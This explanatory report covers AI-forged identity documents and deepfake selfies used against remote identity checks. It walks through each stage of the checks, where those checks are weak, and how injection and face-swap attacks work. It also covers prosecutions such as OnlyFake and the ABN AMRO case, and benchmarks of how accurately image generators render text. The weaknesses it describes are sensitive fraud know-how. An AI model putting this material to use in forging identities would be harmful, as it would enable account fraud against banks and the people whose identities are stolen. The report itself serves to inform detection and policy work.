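# AI-Forged Identity Documents and Biometrics, and Why Detection Lags

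## How a remote identity check works

A remote identity check is a way to confirm someone's identity over the internet. The person photographs an identity document and usually takes a selfie, and an organisation uses the images to decide whether the claimed identity is real and belongs to them. Banks call this "know your customer" (KYC) and do it to meet their legal duties. Tax offices, health services and digital identity schemes use similar checks.

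For years, making a fake document good enough to pass took some skill with a printer or editing software. Image generators, which make pictures from a written description, and editing models, which change an existing picture on request, have reduced the skill needed. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of 53 publications on forged identity documents, concludes that people with minimal technical expertise can now produce high-fidelity document images, and that the benchmarks researchers use to test detection software do not reflect this change. What a forger can do with such an image depends on the steps of the identity check it has to pass.

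### One applicant, step by step

When a woman opens a bank account on her phone with a passport, the bank has to check her identity remotely. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this check into three parts: collecting enough information to single out one person, confirming that the document and its data are authentic, and confirming that the applicant is the person the document was issued to.

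The bank's app first asks her to photograph the passport's data page. NIST requires the picture to be captured live during the session, not taken from a stored file, and requires a test for whether a physical document is present. European rules are similar. According to the software vendor Innovatrics, they rule out a single still image, so the applicant has to hold the document in front of the camera in real time. At best, this step shows that something resembling a passport was in front of the phone. The applicant also controls the lighting, camera and angle, and poor conditions can hide flaws.

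Software then reads the printed text and the machine-readable zone, the lines of capitals and chevrons at the foot of the page. Those lines repeat the holder's name, passport number and dates, and include check digits calculated from the other characters by a fixed rule. NIST requires a comparison between the machine-readable data and the print. This exposes careless alterations, but a careful forger can make the two agree. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies identity products, grades forgeries by sophistication from A to D in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024), and expects even grade B counterfeits to carry correct check digits. The French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, warn in *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* (July 2025) that lighting, focus and distortion can corrupt the text the software extracts, and that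 attackers may exploit this.

NIST also tells organisations to compare the data with an outside record, such as the files of the authority that issued the document. A match means that a person with that name, birth date and number exists. It doesn't show who is holding the phone, since stolen data will also match.

Software then checks the document's authenticity by comparing the image with the expected layout, typeface, fine background pattern and any visible security features for that type of document. It also looks for signs of editing, such as misaligned text, a break in the background around a character or a sudden change of colour in the portrait. A pass means only that the image resembles an image of a genuine document, issued by the proper authority and unaltered.

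The customer then takes a selfie, and a face recognition system turns it and the passport portrait into two lists of numbers, called face embeddings. The system accepts the pair if the lists are close enough. NIST allows a false match rate, which is how often a system takes two different people for the same person, of at most 1 in 10,000, and wants at most 1 in 100 true pairs rejected. Even a system that meets these strict limits depends on the portrait being genuine, so a man who puts his own face on a passport in another person's name will match it as well as any honest customer. Comparing the selfie with the portrait in the issuing authority's records would expose him. NIST permits this, but a bank needs access to those records.

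A liveness check is software that judges whether a live person is in front of the camera, which guards against someone holding up a photograph of the document's true holder. NIST sets a looser limit here, requiring that fewer than 7 in 100 staged impersonations get through. Even a perfect result would not show that the images came from the camera.

Rules differ on whether a person then reviews the case. NIST recommends manual review of automated decisions about forged media but recognises checks that run without staff. The European standard, ETSI's *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), is stricter. Armata (2022), presenting an earlier version, explained that a check could be fully automatic with a digital identity document but needed manual review if it relied on a scan of a physical one. Namirial, a certified vendor, confirms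 in *Why ETSI TS 119 461 certification matters for remote onboarding* that the 2025 version still requires operator review for physical documents. Biometric Update reported in *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* that the new requirements would become mandatory in May 2026. Operators see only what the phone sends, but the French and German agencies ANSSI and BSI argued in *Remote Identity Proofing* (2023) that trained operators add security because they can judge whether all the material is consistent, including how the applicant behaves.

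### What a photograph loses

Issuers protect passports and identity cards with features that an examiner tests by hand. The National Document Fraud Unit's *Guidance on examining identity documents* (2025), which the UK Home Office publishes for employers, landlords and others, explains how to test each one. Most of the tests involve using a lamp, tilting the document or feeling it with a fingertip.

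| Feature | Test with the document in hand | In an ordinary phone photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Hold the page up to a light and look for soft changes of tone | Missing or faint, because the light falls on the front |
| Security paper | Shine ultraviolet light on it; genuine paper stays dull | Missing |
| Raised (intaglio) ink | Feel it with a finger, or view it at a low angle | A flat pattern |
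| Colour-changing ink | Tilt the document and watch the colour change | One colour |
| Hologram | Tilt and rotate it to see different designs | One frozen view, or glare |
| Fine background print | Look through a magnifier for solid lines, not dots | Depends on focus, resolution and compression |
| Chip | Read it electronically | Missing |

According to a 2025 paper by the French and German agencies, issuers design identity documents mainly for face-to-face inspection, and a remote check cannot adequately validate tactile, ultraviolet, infrared or microprint features. Video helps a little because the applicant can tilt the page to make the hologram move. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, designed its 2017 rules for video identification around these limits. The rules accept only documents whose security features show clearly in white light and remain visible when transmitted as images,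 according to a *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines* sent to the European Banking Authority. FIDO excludes some official documents from its certification tests because they have too few features for software to judge through a phone.

Video checks are also vulnerable. In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, demonstrated attacks on video identification. The two agencies' 2023 release cites this work as evidence that computer graphics can change the information on a document in a video stream with simple preparation and little effort.

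A forger who only has to fool a camera therefore has much less to make. Security paper, raised ink and a working hologram are needed only if somebody touches or tilts the document. Otherwise, a picture of them is enough. Das and colleagues stress that a fully synthetic document need not contain any authentic material, which undermines detection methods that rely on reflections, holograms or the texture of the card. The picture still has to show plausible data and reach the system through a live capture. The chip is the exception, because software can verify its contents mathematically instead of by appearance. The agencies call chip reading the most secure way to take data from a document, though some EU countries restrict access to the chip by law.

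### Four kinds of false identity

An *altered genuine document* is an authentic document in which someone has swapped the portrait, replaced a page or changed the date of birth. For a remote check, a forger can edit a photograph of a real passport without altering the passport itself. Nearly everything in the picture is then authentic, and a detector has to find the small part that is not.

A *counterfeit* is an imitation document made from scratch. Document examiners reserve "forgery" for altered documents, but in everyday usage it also covers counterfeits. Examiners also see "fantasy" documents, which come from states or bodies that have no authority to issue them.

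A *stolen genuine document used by someone else* passes every test of the document because it is genuine. Only the face comparison and the liveness check can stop the thief from getting the account. In the simplest case, the impostor looks like the holder. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives a newer example, a deepfake video (one that AI has generated or altered) of the person on a stolen driving licence.

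A *synthetic identity* is an invented person assembled from real and made-up data. The fraudster still needs a document for this person, often a counterfeit. Comparing the selfie with that counterfeit gives little protection, since the fraudster supplies both faces. Outside records matter more here, and NIST recommends checking the data against authoritative sources and searching death registers for the claimed person.

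These categories can overlap in one application. A counterfeit passport may combine a real person's name and number with the forger's own portrait. The data then match the records and the face matches the document, so only the authenticity check can catch the forgery.

### Where the fake enters

Security specialists also classify attacks by where the fake enters the system. In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows a real camera a fake object, such as a printed card, a passport image on a screen, a photograph of a face, or a silicone mask. In an *injection attack*, the attacker replaces the camera's output with fake images or video, so the fake doesn't have to exist as a physical object. Both methods work for faces and documents.

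The category of an attack depends on how the fake reaches the system, not on how it was made. A deepfake playing on a tablet in front of a phone is a presentation attack, and the same file sent straight into the data stream is an injection attack. The agencies' 2023 release grouped filming manipulated images on a screen with injection, but their 2025 paper counts it as presentation. Injection attacks don't necessarily use AI. The identity-checking company Persona (2026) analysed over 27 million fraudulent selfies for its report on the first half of 2026 and found that, among injection attacks, videos of real people were more common than AI selfies. Most attempts overall were simple presentation attacks, although the count includes only fraud that Persona recognised.

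The two routes leave different traces. A camera pointed at a screen often records moiré, a rippling pattern that appears when the screen's pixels and the camera's don't line up, and a photographed print may show the printer's dots. An injected image was not photographed from a screen or print, so Das and colleagues warn that detectors trained on such traces may fail against it. Live capture and liveness checks still help somewhat, since an injected fake has to pass them too. But NIST considers them insufficient and also requires checks on the source of the images, such as whether the phone is running a virtual camera, a program that imitates a real one.

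Testing has advanced further for faces than for documents. In 2025 the French and German agencies cited European and international specifications for testing face checks against both kinds of attack, but called for equivalent test criteria for documents.

### Missed forgeries, false alarms and the threshold

Detection software usually gives each document a score rather than a yes or no. The scale might, for example, run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning the document is more likely to be genuine. The organisation chooses a threshold, and the system accepts documents that score above it.

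| Setting | Threshold | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 40 | 30 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Strict | 70 | 5 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The *missed-forgery rate* is the share of forgeries or staged attacks that the system accepts as genuine. It is 30% at the loose setting and 5% at the strict one. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of genuine documents or people that the system rejects as fake. It is 3% at the loose setting and 20% at the strict one. The software is the same in both rows; only the threshold differs. If both rates were 10% at a threshold of 55, the *equal error rate* would be 10%. This single number is convenient for comparing systems, though few organisations would choose to operate at that threshold. In the international standard for testing presentation attacks, the missed-forgery rate is called APCER and the false-alarm rate is called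 BPCER. In document trials, they are called DFAR and DFRR.

NIST caps both the missed-forgery rate and the false-alarm rate at 10% for automated document checks. The imaginary system misses too many forgeries at its loose setting and raises too many false alarms at its strict one, so it complies only near the middle. FIDO is stricter and fixes one threshold for the whole test, so a vendor can't quote missed forgeries at a strict setting and false alarms at a loose one. It also requires the upper end of a 95% confidence interval to stay below 10%. A system that missed 10 of 100 forgeries would fail, because with so small a sample the interval extends to about 16%.

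The result also depends on what the tester counts as a forgery. The 2024 version of FIDO's image test treats an unedited scan of a genuine document as genuine because it does not examine whether the original is physically present. A system could therefore score well while accepting a scan of a stolen passport.

If 100 of every 100,000 applicants are forgers, the strict setting stops 95 of them and turns away 19,980 honest people. The loose setting stops 70 and turns away 2,997. To stop 25 more forgers, the bank turns away nearly 17,000 more honest people, who must try again, wait for a member of staff or go elsewhere. Forgers can also try again, and the strict setting still misses one attempt in twenty. The French and German agencies note that repeating an attack is easier online than at a counter.

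## What court cases and police investigations show

Court cases and police investigations cover forgeries that people sold or used, and they record prices, methods and sometimes how many attempts succeeded. The two most detailed cases reached sentencing in June 2026. In one, a man ran a website that sold pictures of fake documents. In the other, a man opened dozens of accounts at a Dutch bank in other people's names.

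### What OnlyFake sold

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of passports, driving licences and other identity documents from about 2021 to 2024. Its Ukrainian creator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in New York on 26 February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud with identification documents. According to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026), customers used a menu to order a driving licence from any of the fifty US states, a US passport or Social Security card, or a passport from about 56 other countries. They also chose whether the picture looked like a scan or a photograph of the document on a surface such as a table. They paid in cryptocurrency, got discounts on bulk orders and could buy as many as 1,000 documents at once.

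Journalists tested the product before the police did. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*, published in February 2024, describes its reporter paying $15 for a fake and making a California licence with an invented name, address and signature, pictured on a fluffy carpet. The reporter then used a second fake to get through a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. That fake, a British passport, passed on the first try, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a blog post that summarises the indictment. This was one success against one company in early 2024. Former employees said the exchange tightened its checks afterwards, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, a Russian summary of a later interview with Nazarenko.

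OnlyFake went offline soon after 404 Media published its findings, but it must have come back, because Frank on Fraud reports that undercover FBI agents bought five documents from it in May and June 2024: a New York identity card, a New York driving licence, a US passport, a US passport card and a Social Security card. OnlyFake delivered all five. A customer service worker also advised an agent on getting past the checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, which undercut the site's disclaimer that its products were only for use "as a joke for friends".

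Less is known about the buyers. According to Antipov, a group of United Nations experts wrote to Nazarenko in February 2024 to ask for information. They believed that North Korean IT workers had used OnlyFake's passports and licences to register under false names with freelance job sites, social networks and payment services. Nazarenko refused to provide the information. He cashed out his earnings through an exchange account in his real name.

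### A week, then a minute

Prosecutors said little in their announcement about how Nazarenko made the documents. The account of his methods comes from Nazarenko himself, who spoke for months with Joseph Cox, the journalist who had exposed the site. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) also draws on court records and an interview with Nazarenko's lawyer, but the working times are Nazarenko's own claims.

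He started by editing passport scans in Photoshop, changing the portrait, the printed details and the machine-readable zone. He sometimes worked for more than twelve hours at a stretch, and one high-quality document could take up to a week. Templates made the work faster, but he still found it slow. He then built a website that put each customer's details into the template automatically. He added generative AI only when it became widely available.

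| Stage | How a document was made | Time for one document |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Nazarenko edited a scan | Up to a week |
| Templates | Nazarenko filled in a prepared blank | Shorter, but still slow |
| Website | Software filled in the blank | No handwork for each order |
| Website with generative AI | Software also made faces and backgrounds | Under a minute, by Frank on Fraud's account |

Most of the labour saving therefore came from ordinary automation. Because software filled in the templates, customers didn't need to know how to use an image editor, and Nazarenko didn't have to spend extra time on each sale. 404 Media reported that the site could also process hundreds of documents at once from a spreadsheet, which doesn't require machine learning either.

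Machine learning added realism and variety. Antipov reports that Nazarenko's team used neural networks, the type of software behind modern image generators, for the faces and backgrounds. A generated portrait gives an invented person a face without using a real person's photograph. A generated background makes the image look like a photograph a customer took at home, which matters because many companies ask for a photograph of the document instead of a flat scan. The passport or licence itself still came from a template, which Nazarenko had built from scans of real documents.

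This division of labour affects detection. Documents made from one template should share small details, such as the same flaw in the same place, even when the names and portraits differ. A company could notice this by comparing new applications with earlier ones. It would have more trouble linking the documents by their photo backgrounds if software generates a new carpet or table each time.

The OnlyFake court case does not show how much AI mattered. In 2024 the site advertised its use of "neural networks", and 404 Media confirmed that it worked almost instantly but did not confirm how it worked. Press coverage of the prosecution routinely calls OnlyFake an AI service, but prosecutors did not mention AI when they announced the guilty plea, and the offence would have been the same if every picture had come from a template.

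Frank on Fraud dates Nazarenko's first $15 passports to 2020, about two years before text-to-image generators reached the general public. If that date is right, the low price predates those tools, which improved the passports without making them cheaper. A successful fraud costs the buyer more than $15, since some fakes fail and an account is worth little until someone moves money through it.

### Why 10,000 documents do not make $1.2 million

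Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million, which prosecutors described as the proceeds of OnlyFake's activity. They said customers had used the site to generate about 10,000 documents. At $15 each, those would bring in $150,000. To earn $1.2 million, OnlyFake would have had to sell 80,000 documents at that price, or more with bulk discounts.

The wording of the announcement partly resolves the puzzle. Prosecutors gave both sales figures as minimums: "at least approximately" 10,000 documents and at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most likely, 10,000 is the number investigators could document and the true total was much higher. The valuation date may also matter, because customers paid in cryptocurrency. Its price rose and fell sharply over those years, so the same coins could be worth far more by the time of the plea than on the day of the sale. The announcement gives no unit price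 or forfeiture calculation, so both explanations are inferences.

Dividing one figure by the other would give $120 per document, eight times the price the reporter paid. OnlyFake's own advertising would overstate sales, because it describes only what the software could supposedly do. The site claimed it could make up to 20,000 documents a day, enough to produce the prosecutors' entire total in twelve hours.

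### The sentence

The offence carried a maximum of 15 years in prison. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced Nazarenko to the year he had already spent in custody, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Citing court papers, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reports in *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026) that he had admitted one of seven counts, and that the court dropped the other six at the prosecution's request and ordered his removal to Ukraine.

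Antipov had expected to take a commercial flight home right after the hearing, but immigration officers detained him, by his account for another two months. He says he reached Ukraine in August and later moved to Thailand. He told Cox that the project had grown faster than his understanding of its consequences. He also admitted that he used to justify the sales by telling himself that whoever used the fakes was responsible.

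### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

OnlyFake's records cover its sales but contain almost nothing about what happened when customers submitted the fakes. The Dutch case covers that later step. ABN AMRO, one of the largest banks in the Netherlands, let people open an account by submitting a photo of an identity document and a selfie. In 2025, a man from Amsterdam used this process to open accounts in the names of dozens of strangers.

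*Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (DutchNews.nl) describes a March 2026 trial at which the court heard that some of the stolen identity documents came from social media. Others came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat to rent in Amsterdam and were asked for a copy of their identity document, supposedly for verification.

Because the documents were genuine, the main obstacle was the face comparison. Prosecutors told the court that he had used doctored images of his own face. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a case study by Brightside, a company that sells security training, describes him using face-swap software to merge his features with each victim's portrait. The altered selfie only had to resemble the portrait closely enough for the face recognition system to match the two.

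He had only copies of the victims' passports, which he had received by message or taken from social media. A check that reliably detected whether a physical document was present should have been hard for him to pass. Brightside notes that public reporting has not established how the altered selfies reached the bank, so the case can't be classed as either a presentation attack or an injection attack.

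The scheme was discovered when one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. Brightside reports that the automated comparison had passed the pair and that a human reviewer noticed the problem. This case is weak evidence that people are better than software at the task, because reviewers may have approved some of the earlier applications and nobody has published the number of attempts that the bank rejected.

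The bank's investigation led prosecutors to conventional evidence. The man had several of the photographs and documents on his phone and had transferred money to some of the accounts. Brightside adds that security cameras had filmed him depositing large sums of cash, and that he was carrying envelopes of debit cards and PINs along with dozens of fake identity documents. His phone also showed that he had asked ChatGPT how banks verify identity and how someone might get around the checks, but he had not used it to make the images.

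In court he denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos and that another person had produced the images while controlling his computer remotely. DutchNews.nl had expected a ruling on 31 March, but the Amsterdam court convicted him on 17 June 2026. *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), published that day by the news aggregator Drimble, reports a sentence of thirty months in prison, six of them suspended, and puts the number of accounts at 47, up from 46. Van Dijke (2026) reported the same prison term for the Dutch broadcaster RTL in *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*.

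Prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation for ABN AMRO, but the court awarded just over €13,000, or less than €300 per account, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Criminals also used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller poses as a bank employee and talks someone into moving their savings. The award covers only what the man owed the bank, not those victims' losses.

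### Shorter cases

A case in Hong Kong is unusual because the police figures include failed attempts. In April 2025 officers arrested eight people who had used 21 stolen identity cards to apply for bank accounts 44 times, Brightside reports. About 30 applications succeeded. The group had merged a member's face with the cardholder's portrait, much as in Amsterdam. The success rate of two in three may not apply to banks generally, because a gang is likely to return to a bank that has already accepted one of its applications. The group used each stolen card about twice on average.

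In August 2025 the US Attorney's Office in New Mexico announced the seizure of VerifTools, a larger competitor of OnlyFake. The marketplace sold fake licences from all fifty US states, and documents from other countries, for as little as nine dollars. The FBI linked about $6.4 million in proceeds to the site, more than five times what Nazarenko forfeited. Dutch police seized servers in Amsterdam as part of the operation. The FBI had opened its investigation in 2022, about three years before the seizure.

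Forged documents can also be used in phishing. In September 2025 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to the North Korean state, had used ChatGPT to help make an image of a South Korean military identity card. The hackers sent it with emails that imitated a defence institution and led to malicious software. The card only had to look plausible to the email's recipient, so the case is not evidence about how well identity checks detect forgeries. The attribution to Kimsuky is the company's own finding, not a court's.

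Other criminals use stolen identities instead of forged ones. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty in Washington in November 2025 to charges arising from a scheme that stole US citizens' identities and sold them to North Korean IT workers. The workers used them to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to *Ukrainian Pleads Guilty in DC in Laptop Farm Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. Didenko agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. The UN experts thought that North Korean IT workers had also bought OnlyFake's documents, so these workers may have used both forged and stolen identities.

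### Who appears in the record

These cases prove that certain methods worked at least once. They also give unusually firm evidence of prices, because an FBI agent or journalist who buys a fake knows what it cost. Court records show how many people a fraud can involve. Nazarenko had customer service staff and paid for scans of other people's documents. The accounts in Amsterdam were useful only because people telephoned victims and handled the cash. A forged picture was one of several purchases, and the forgers often had no part in the later theft.

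Court records can't show how common such frauds are, because they include only people whom investigators caught. OnlyFake advertised openly and attracted a journalist's attention. The man in Amsterdam submitted a selfie that didn't match the document. More careful offenders are less likely to appear in court records, and a bank that never discovers a false account has nothing to report to the police. Prosecutors counted how many documents OnlyFake generated, but not how many passed a check.

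The number of prosecutions is no better a measure. Prosecutors in New York called Nazarenko's charges among the first ever for digital fake identification documents, so the lack of earlier cases may reflect how authorities used the law rather than a lack of forgers. His arrest did not end the trade. Frank on Fraud cites the detection company Resistant AI, which found similar services with larger collections of templates and more visitors than OnlyFake ever had, though Resistant AI profits from concern about such services.

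Cases also reach court late. Nazarenko was sentenced in 2026 for sales that ended in 2024, and the accounts in Amsterdam date from 2025. By the time of the verdicts, forgers could use newer tools than either man had.

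## Tests of how well image generators forge documents

Tests of the generators are more recent than the court cases, and testers can count failures as well as successes. Published results differ on how good the forgeries are, mainly because the testers used different standards.

### How a generator draws a document

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a large collection of pictures and mix each of them with random noise, like the speckle on an untuned television:

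noisy picture = *a* × original + *b* × noise

As *a* falls and *b* rises, the picture disappears into the speckle. The model estimates the noise in the mixture, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate, averaged over the whole picture. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description. Some newer generators, including the one in GPT-4o, instead build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

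The method suits landscapes because a mountain can have almost any shape and still look real. A passport from a given country has one correct typeface, layout and background pattern, and anyone with a genuine specimen can check a forgery against it. Training does little to enforce this exactness, because one wrong digit in a passport number changes so few pixels that the average error barely changes. Many diffusion models also work on a compressed copy of the image to save computing time, and compression blurs details such as the fine curved lines behind the text.

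The fields also have to agree with each other. On a passport, the machine-readable zone has to match the printed details and contain correct check digits. A model that only makes each area look right doesn't calculate those digits, but a system that plans the text with a language model before drawing may get them right.

### Portrait, text or whole document

A forger can use a generator to replace a document's portrait, rewrite its text or draw the entire document. The first two usually involve inpainting, in which the user marks part of a picture and the model regenerates it to fit the rest.

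Vinogradov's *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (January 2026) tested portrait replacement on privately owned documents and plastic cards. One set of trials used generated faces meant to look laser-engraved, but they came out as grey digital photographs with the wrong kind of grain. Another used ready-made synthetic faces meant to look inkjet-printed, but the grain was too regular and lacked the tiny dots that a printer leaves. The models also changed parts of the card outside the marked area. They smoothed away background patterns that ran into the portrait and made tiny print unreadable, so a detector can also look for signs of forgery beyond the face.

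Even to change one text field, an image generator has to produce exact characters in an exact typeface. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Stable Diffusion, a freely available model, as part of *IDSPACE*, a project that makes artificial identity documents for testing fraud detectors. Using up to 40 sample Albanian identity cards, they replaced the surname area on each card with one from another card and checked whether the model could restore the right name. Most of the card stayed intact, but the surnames often had wrong letters, and adjusting the model did not reliably fix them. Das and colleagues describe similar faults in FantasyID, a research collection of manipulated cards: mismatched fonts, overlapping characters and background patterns that the model only partly restored.

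A model has the most chances to make mistakes when it draws the whole document. Xie and colleagues trained an older version of Stable Diffusion on 40 Albanian cards, but it failed to reproduce the layout, lettering and security features. They then gave two OpenAI models a sample card to imitate. GPT-4o left some details unchanged, including the expiry date, and shifted several fields. GPT-Image-1 replaced all the personal details but changed the background enough that a person could easily notice. Neither matched the size and style of the lettering. The paper is from September 2026, but both models are from 2025, and the paper shows only one picture from each.

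Forgers can avoid many of these problems by combining methods. Das and colleagues note that large models can help reconstruct a blank layout from a picture of a real card, and the details can then be added with ordinary editing software. OnlyFake also relied on templates, and Vinogradov found traces of standard image-editing software in the metadata of sample pictures from VerifTools.

### Two standards of success

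The best-known demonstration came in April 2025, when Borys Musielak, a Polish engineer and investor, used ChatGPT to make a fake passport. According to Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards*, he claimed that it could pass most automated identity checks and called image-based checks "officially obsolete". Other users then made Indian identity and tax cards. Musielak showed that a general-purpose chatbot could produce a passport that looked real on social media, but he offered no evidence that it would pass an identity check.

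Vinogradov examined such claims, which were common on LinkedIn, and concluded that the risk of forensically authentic forgeries "may be overestimated". The tests used unmodified versions of Stable Diffusion, Qwen, Flux, Google's Nano Banana and other models. Documents generated from a description alone often had nonsense text, malformed fingers holding the card, or surfaces too clean for something carried in a wallet. Requests for a California licence produced pictures of bears, and requests for British documents produced Union Jacks.

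In another experiment, ten models received a clean picture of a document and had to place it in an ordinary scene, such as on a wooden table, without changing it. However, they redrew parts of the document. Security features lost their fine relief, letters changed shape, and some cards were the wrong size for their surroundings. Vinogradov judged the results by eye, as a document examiner would, and published no success rates. The paper is good evidence of the kinds of errors these models made in January 2026, but not of how often they made them.

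AI or Not's *AI Generates Fake IDs* (2026) describes a test that seems to contradict this. The company, which sells software for detecting AI images, tried 16 commercial generators using requests that had circulated on the social network X since late April 2026. The generators produced an identity document in 69 of 75 attempts (92%). The testers graded a picture high-fidelity if it was plausible and had no noticeable defects, and low-fidelity if it was recognisable but visibly flawed, for example with the wrong fonts or garbled fine print. Five generators reached the high-fidelity grade: Google's Nano Banana and Imagen 4 Ultra, ChatGPT's Images 2.0, Recraft v4 and Grok. They took less than a minute per picture on average.

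The 92% figure therefore measures how often the generators complied, even when the forgeries were poor. The title of the company's press release, AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), presents this share of attempts as a share of models. Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reported that most of the models could make realistic documents, although only five of the 16 did so by the company's own grading. The test also included only 75 attempts, fewer than five per generator on average, spread across documents from 17 countries and 16 US states, so it can't establish how well any one generator imitates any one document.

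AI or Not also has a commercial interest in the result. Its introduction to the full report, *Synthetic Identity Documents at Scale* (2026), lists its detector's perfect score among the findings. But the company acknowledges that it judged only how the pictures looked to people. It did not test them against document software, check digits or a live identity check, and plans to do so in a later study.

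The two sets of results are compatible because the tests checked different things. Vinogradov magnified security features to see whether they showed the marks of real printing and engraving, while AI or Not asked whether a reviewer would notice anything wrong. A picture can lack those marks and still look right to a reviewer. The studies also tested some different generators, since ChatGPT's Images 2.0 appeared after Vinogradov's paper, but newer models can't explain the whole disagreement. Both studies tested Google's Nano Banana, perhaps in different versions. Vinogradov found degraded security patterns in its pictures, while AI or Not gave it the top grade.

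How good a forgery needs to be depends on the check. Many security features don't show in a phone photograph. Vinogradov concedes that poor light, low resolution and compression hide the flaws the paper describes, and that some companies seem to rely mostly on a document's general appearance. For a company that accepts one mediocre still image, AI or Not's standard is closer to what a forger has to meet. Vinogradov's objections matter much more if a company requires a sharp image and a video of the applicant tilting the card. Neither study tested its pictures against a working check, so neither gives a pass rate for either kind of company.

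### How fast the text is improving

Text is the easiest part of a forged document to score, because software can read it back and compare it with the request. Das and colleagues report 200 attempts to rewrite fields on identity cards in three scripts. The characters were well formed and in the right script in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese fields and 6% of Bengali fields. If each script had an equal share of the attempts, those rates represent about 65 successes in English, eight in Chinese and four in Bengali. Their examples include invented Chinese characters and malformed Tamil ones, and complex personal names were especially difficult.

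On that evidence, documents in non-Latin scripts look harder to forge, and badly formed characters could help detectors spot fakes. This protection may not last. Das and colleagues published the figures in July 2026 but don't attribute them to a named model, and general tests show that some generators had become much better at Chinese by then.

The longest comparable series of scores comes from LongText-Bench, which tests how accurately generators reproduce passages of text. A perfect score is 1. Developers of new image models often publish their rivals' scores alongside their own, and the table combines scores from three such papers: *LLaDA-Image* (2026), *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) and *WeLM-Image* (2026).

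| Model | Available | English | Chinese | Score reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus Pro | January 2025 | 0.019 | 0.006 | *LLaDA-Image* |
| GPT-Image-1 | April 2025 | 0.956 | 0.619 | *LLaDA-Image* |
| Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 0.975 | 0.854 | *WeLM-Image* |
| GPT-Image-2 | By April 2026 | 0.960 | 0.961 | *Boogu-Image-0.1* |
| GPT-Image-2 | By April 2026 | 0.981 | 0.963 | *WeLM-Image* |

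The jump between the first two rows is weak evidence of the pace of progress, because Janus Pro was a small open model from a different developer and was never a leader at drawing text. Comparing OpenAI's models with each other is fairer. Their English text was already close to perfect in spring 2025, and their Chinese text went from about 60% correct to almost all correct in a year. The two English scores for GPT-Image-2 differ by 0.021, so a smaller gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

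The Boogu developers point out that the passages on this test are also short, with fewer than 100 characters, and that a good score doesn't guarantee good results in a dense layout. A passport's machine-readable zone has 88 characters, and the printed fields add more.

Scores are lower when the text is spread around the picture. The CVTG-2K test requires two to five separate pieces of text in one image, such as a poster or street scene. GPT-Image-2 got 90.1% of the words right and Nano Banana Pro 77.9%, according to the WeLM-Image developers. Xie and colleagues divide a West Virginia driving licence into 21 fields. If each field were one word and GPT-Image-2 got each right 90.1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 11% of its licences would have no mistakes. The real share could be quite different, since licences aren't posters and errors tend to cluster. Even at 11%, a patient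 forger could keep generating images until one had no mistakes.

*TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is a harder test with 1,600 tasks based on real posters, slides, signs and other text-heavy images. Some tasks require more than 1,000 characters. It scores the shapes of the letters separately from the accuracy of the complete text, which includes missing, extra and substituted words. GPT-Image-2 scored about 98 out of 100 for letter shapes and 97 for layout and style, but only about 71 for complete text. The paper also reports that older tests conceal such weaknesses. GPT-Image-2 and an open model, GLM-Image, had almost identical Chinese scores on LongText-Bench but very different scores on *TextCanvasBench*.

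*UltraText Bench* (2026), from October, reports the same pattern in other models. Z-Image-Turbo, for example, scored 74 for clarity but only 41 for fidelity to the requested text, which means that sharp, well-formed letters can spell the wrong thing. A reviewer looking for smudged print on a forged passport would probably miss that kind of mistake, but software that compares the fields with each other could catch it.

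Progress also varies by language and developer. At one level of UltraText Bench, GPT Image 1.5 scored 77 in English and 18 in Chinese, while Boogu's basic model scored 58 in English and 83 in Chinese. A forger could therefore choose one generator for English text and another for Chinese, and a single score for "AI" in either language would be misleading.

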